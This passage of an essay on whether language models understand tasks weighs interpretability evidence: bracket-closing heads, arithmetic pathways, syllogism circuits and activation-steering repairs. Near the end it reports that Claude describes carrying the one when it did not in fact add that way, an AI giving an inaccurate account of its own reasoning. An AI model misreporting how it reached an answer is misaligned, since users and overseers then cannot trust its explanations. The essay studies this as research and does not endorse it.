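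GPT-2 XL is a hard case for the ability account. Before the boost it could not close four brackets, so on this account it didn't understand the task. After the boost it was almost perfect, without any further training. A defender can say that the model had the ability all along but something masked it, as mittens mask a pianist's ability to play. But to distinguish a masked ability from a missing one, the defender has to look inside the model, which is the rival account's approach.

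The structure account has the opposite problem, because it seems to imply that GPT-2 XL understood the task while getting it wrong every time. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example that makes this implication harder to accept. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't understand it. So the structure account has to require that a system use the structure it contains. Unlike the ripples, GPT-2 XL's good heads do push its answer in the right direction, but not strongly enough to determine it.

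### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann, who also worked on the 2026 taxi study, think that the ordinary concept of understanding suits people better than language models. We assume that the abilities to explain something, predict it and do it come from one source, so we count failure at one against the others. This works well enough for people, but in a language model many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and add their results to a shared internal state. Queloz and Beckmann call such a system polyphonic and compare it to a jury room where a new panel arrives every morning and works from the notes that earlier panels left.

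Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither pathway can add by itself, but together they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

Queloz and Beckmann draw on this example for the first of two mistakes they warn against, the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that an answer doesn't come from understanding because a shortcut helped produce it. The shortcut may be one part of a sound method. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a broader version of this mistake, which is to dismiss a capacity because a system doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for this.

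Researchers commit the localisation fallacy when they find a sound mechanism in a model, see that it is inactive in some other cases, and conclude that the model has no sound basis for its answers in those cases. This is a fallacy because a model may have several mechanisms for the same task. In a 2026 study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, penalising the reuse of connections, and found several sets with little overlap.

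Both warnings are correct about what the findings prove, but the findings are still evidence. If the only sound mechanism anyone has found in a model does not affect its output, the model is more likely to be guessing or using a poor method.

Queloz and Beckmann add two reasons why a competent model might fail, besides interference and too little room to compute. A sound mechanism may stay inactive, or the model may apply it wrongly. Their example of wrong application is the taxi model, which had a good map but lost its place on it.

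The example of dormancy is less convincing. Llama-3 does arithmetic with rules that each become active only for numbers in a certain range, which is also what we would expect from a model that hasn't grasped addition in general. To show that a rule is dormant, someone would have to activate it outside its usual range and get correct answers.

Another study they cite comes closer to this. It found that a base model could already make the moves typical of the reasoning model built from it, such as planning and backtracking. A simple classifier that chose when to nudge the base model towards each move closed most of the performance gap between the two. The base model lacked the ability to choose when to make these moves, and knowing when to backtrack is arguably part of understanding a problem.

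Queloz and Beckmann describe such cases by distinguishing the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's sound mechanisms are. Hold is how reliably the model applies those mechanisms correctly and how reliably they determine its output.

Suppose two models each get half of a set of problems right. One has a rule that covers only half the problems and always follows it. The other has a rule that covers them all, but something else overrides it half the time. Queloz and Beckmann think only inspecting the models' internals can tell them apart. But rewording the problems can sometimes do it too, because the first model should keep failing on the same problems, while the second may fail on different ones. This won't help if the override depends on what the problem is about.

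### Plausible and implausible syllogisms

Their other main example of interference is an override of this kind. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from them, whether or not they are true. "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" is valid, but language models, like people, are less likely to accept it than a valid argument with a sensible conclusion. Queloz and Beckmann write that one mechanism in the model correctly processes the logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to the content override it.

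Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) provide some of the evidence for such a mechanism in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They prompted GPT-2 Medium with texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and studied how it came to favour C over B. At first it favoured B because it was repeating the first premise. Then one attention head suppressed B, the term that occurs in both premises, and other heads carried C forward to the answer.

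Suppressing the shared term produces the right answer here, but it is hardly logic. As a general rule, it would also lead from "All A are B. All C are B" to "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues deny that the mechanism uses abstract logical primitives, and on three of the fifteen valid forms they tested, the model's completions were correct less than 10% of the time. Queloz and Beckmann therefore describe the mechanism too generously.

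The other heads may also do more than override this mechanism. Kim and colleagues tested the model on arguments with false premises, such as one concluding that all pilots are blond, and neutralised every head outside the mechanism. The model did worse, so it seems to have needed some of those heads. If they had only been interfering, it should have done at least as well without them.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) suggests instead that models represent validity and plausibility in overlapping ways. The more similar a model's two representations were, the more an argument's content affected the model's judgment. Such a model may never compute a clear answer about validity that other mechanisms could override.

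Attempts to correct the bias provide further evidence. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models whether syllogisms were valid while adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. The best vector raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 58% to 74%. The vector was the same for every syllogism, so it carried no information about which ones were valid, and the model must already have been sensitive to the difference.

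No fixed push helped the larger Llama 3.2 3B overall. Pushing in one direction made the model more accurate on valid arguments, and pushing in the other made it more accurate on invalid ones. The researchers therefore used labelled examples to classify each new argument as valid or invalid from the model's internal state, and chose the direction to match. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, but the classifier had in effect supplied the answers. The result shows that the internal state contained information about validity, much as the ripples contain information about the word.

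### A claim that no failure could refute

According to Queloz and Beckmann, when a model gives a wrong answer, the sound mechanism that could have produced the right one may be missing, dormant, wrongly applied, outweighed by other mechanisms, or short of room to compute. Someone who believes the model has hidden competence can always attribute the error to one of the last four. If no result could ever count against that belief, we could not use it to predict what the model will do.

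Linguists have had this argument about people, because followers of Noam Chomsky attribute most speech errors to performance rather than competence. Millière and Buckner report the objection that such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise a linguist can use them to protect a theory from any counterexample. They add that linguists have rarely supplied this evidence. Some critics doubt that competence and performance are sharply distinct.

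The best reply is to test each excuse by removing the obstacle or repairing the mechanism, which turns the excuse into a prediction that can be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a repair succeeds with probability 0.8 if the model has a sound mechanism and 0.05 if it doesn't. A successful repair then multiplies the odds that the mechanism is there by 16 (0.8/0.05), and a failed one multiplies the odds that it is missing by 4.75 (0.95/0.2).

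Rai and colleagues improved performance on brackets by boosting selected heads, but when they boosted GPT-2 XL's most reliable heads for arithmetic, its accuracy on addition and subtraction stayed at 0%. This makes a hidden ability to add less probable. It also strengthens the result on brackets, because it shows that using labelled examples to choose which heads to boost doesn't by itself create competence.

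A successful repair is good evidence only if the repair doesn't supply the answer. The table compares the main attempts.

| Task and model | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Could the repair supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four brackets, GPT-2 XL | Same heads boosted every time | 0% | about 100% | No |
| Addition, GPT-2 XL | Same heads boosted every time | 0% | 0% | No |
| Multiplication, Pythia-6.9B | Same heads boosted every time | 14% | 35% | No |
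| Syllogisms, Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed push | 58% | 74% | No |
| Syllogisms, Llama 3.2 3B | Push chosen by a classifier | 78% | 93% | Yes |

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fairer way to repair a model's reasoning about syllogisms. The method shifts the model's internal state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" towards its state for "All X need Y". This weakens the influence of the content, but the model still judges whether the syllogism is valid.

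Repairs don't fully answer the objection. A repair can fail because the researchers boosted the wrong attention heads, and Queloz and Beckmann require only that a sound mechanism exist somewhere in the network, so a failed search can't prove that there isn't one. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever claims that the competence is there. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues write that an excuse has to explain the failure better than a missing capacity does.

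### Models too large to inspect

None of the models in the table has more than 7 billion parameters, and nobody can yet reconstruct a frontier model in full. Outsiders usually can't make such repairs to commercial models, because companies keep the models' internal workings private.

Anthropic's researchers, who could inspect the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave it the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. In a simplified reconstruction of the network, the researchers traced a path from the symptoms through a representation of preeclampsia to the answer. When they suppressed that representation, Claude's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which points to a disorder of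 the bile system. This is good evidence about how Claude reached one answer, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it supports trust only in similar cases.

They also argue that if small models can form sound mechanisms, larger ones should be able to as well. This shows only that it is possible, and the evidence is mixed on how strongly such mechanisms control behaviour as models grow. Larger models generally needed fewer boosted heads to close brackets correctly. But Kim and colleagues found that the heads' roles became more complex with size, and they suspect that world knowledge interferes more in larger models.

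Some reasoning models make mistakes that look like interference. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested them on sentences with nested clauses. When asked about a bicycle in one of these sentences, Gemini chose the verb "cycled around" because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". This mistake doesn't show whether Gemini analysed the grammar correctly and plausibility overrode the analysis, or whether it never analysed the grammar correctly at all.

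### What a user can trust

A user may object that hidden competence is useless. If a model represents the right diagnosis internally but a wrong one outweighs it and determines the output, the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis.

Queloz and Beckmann concede much of this when they say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism is present, the model applies it correctly and the mechanism controls the output. By that definition, GPT-2 XL did not understand what it was doing when it closed four brackets wrongly. Their claim that a failure doesn't show a lack of understanding can therefore apply only to understanding of the domain as a whole. This brings them close to the ability account, except that they also require success to come from the right source.

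Deep understanding that does not control a model's behaviour therefore gives a user no reason to trust the model. Depth matters more to developers, because a model that never formed a sound mechanism needs deeper training, while one whose sound mechanism is overridden by others may need only a correction. Depth also matters to the doctor with the puzzling patient, because a model with shallow understanding can be reliable on ordinary cases and fail on hers.

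Users can't judge a model's understanding by asking it to explain itself. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes carrying the one, a method it did not use. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares models' explanations with their results in two technical tasks, speeding up compiled programs and tuning the settings of machine-learning systems. In the task whose causes were harder to observe, the models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes worked. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, though two tasks are too few to show how common either pattern is.

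Queloz and Beckmann hope that companies will one day use the reports they publish with new models to certify that sound mechanisms govern particular tasks. Companies would be inspecting their own models, so users would need an independent way to check the inspection.
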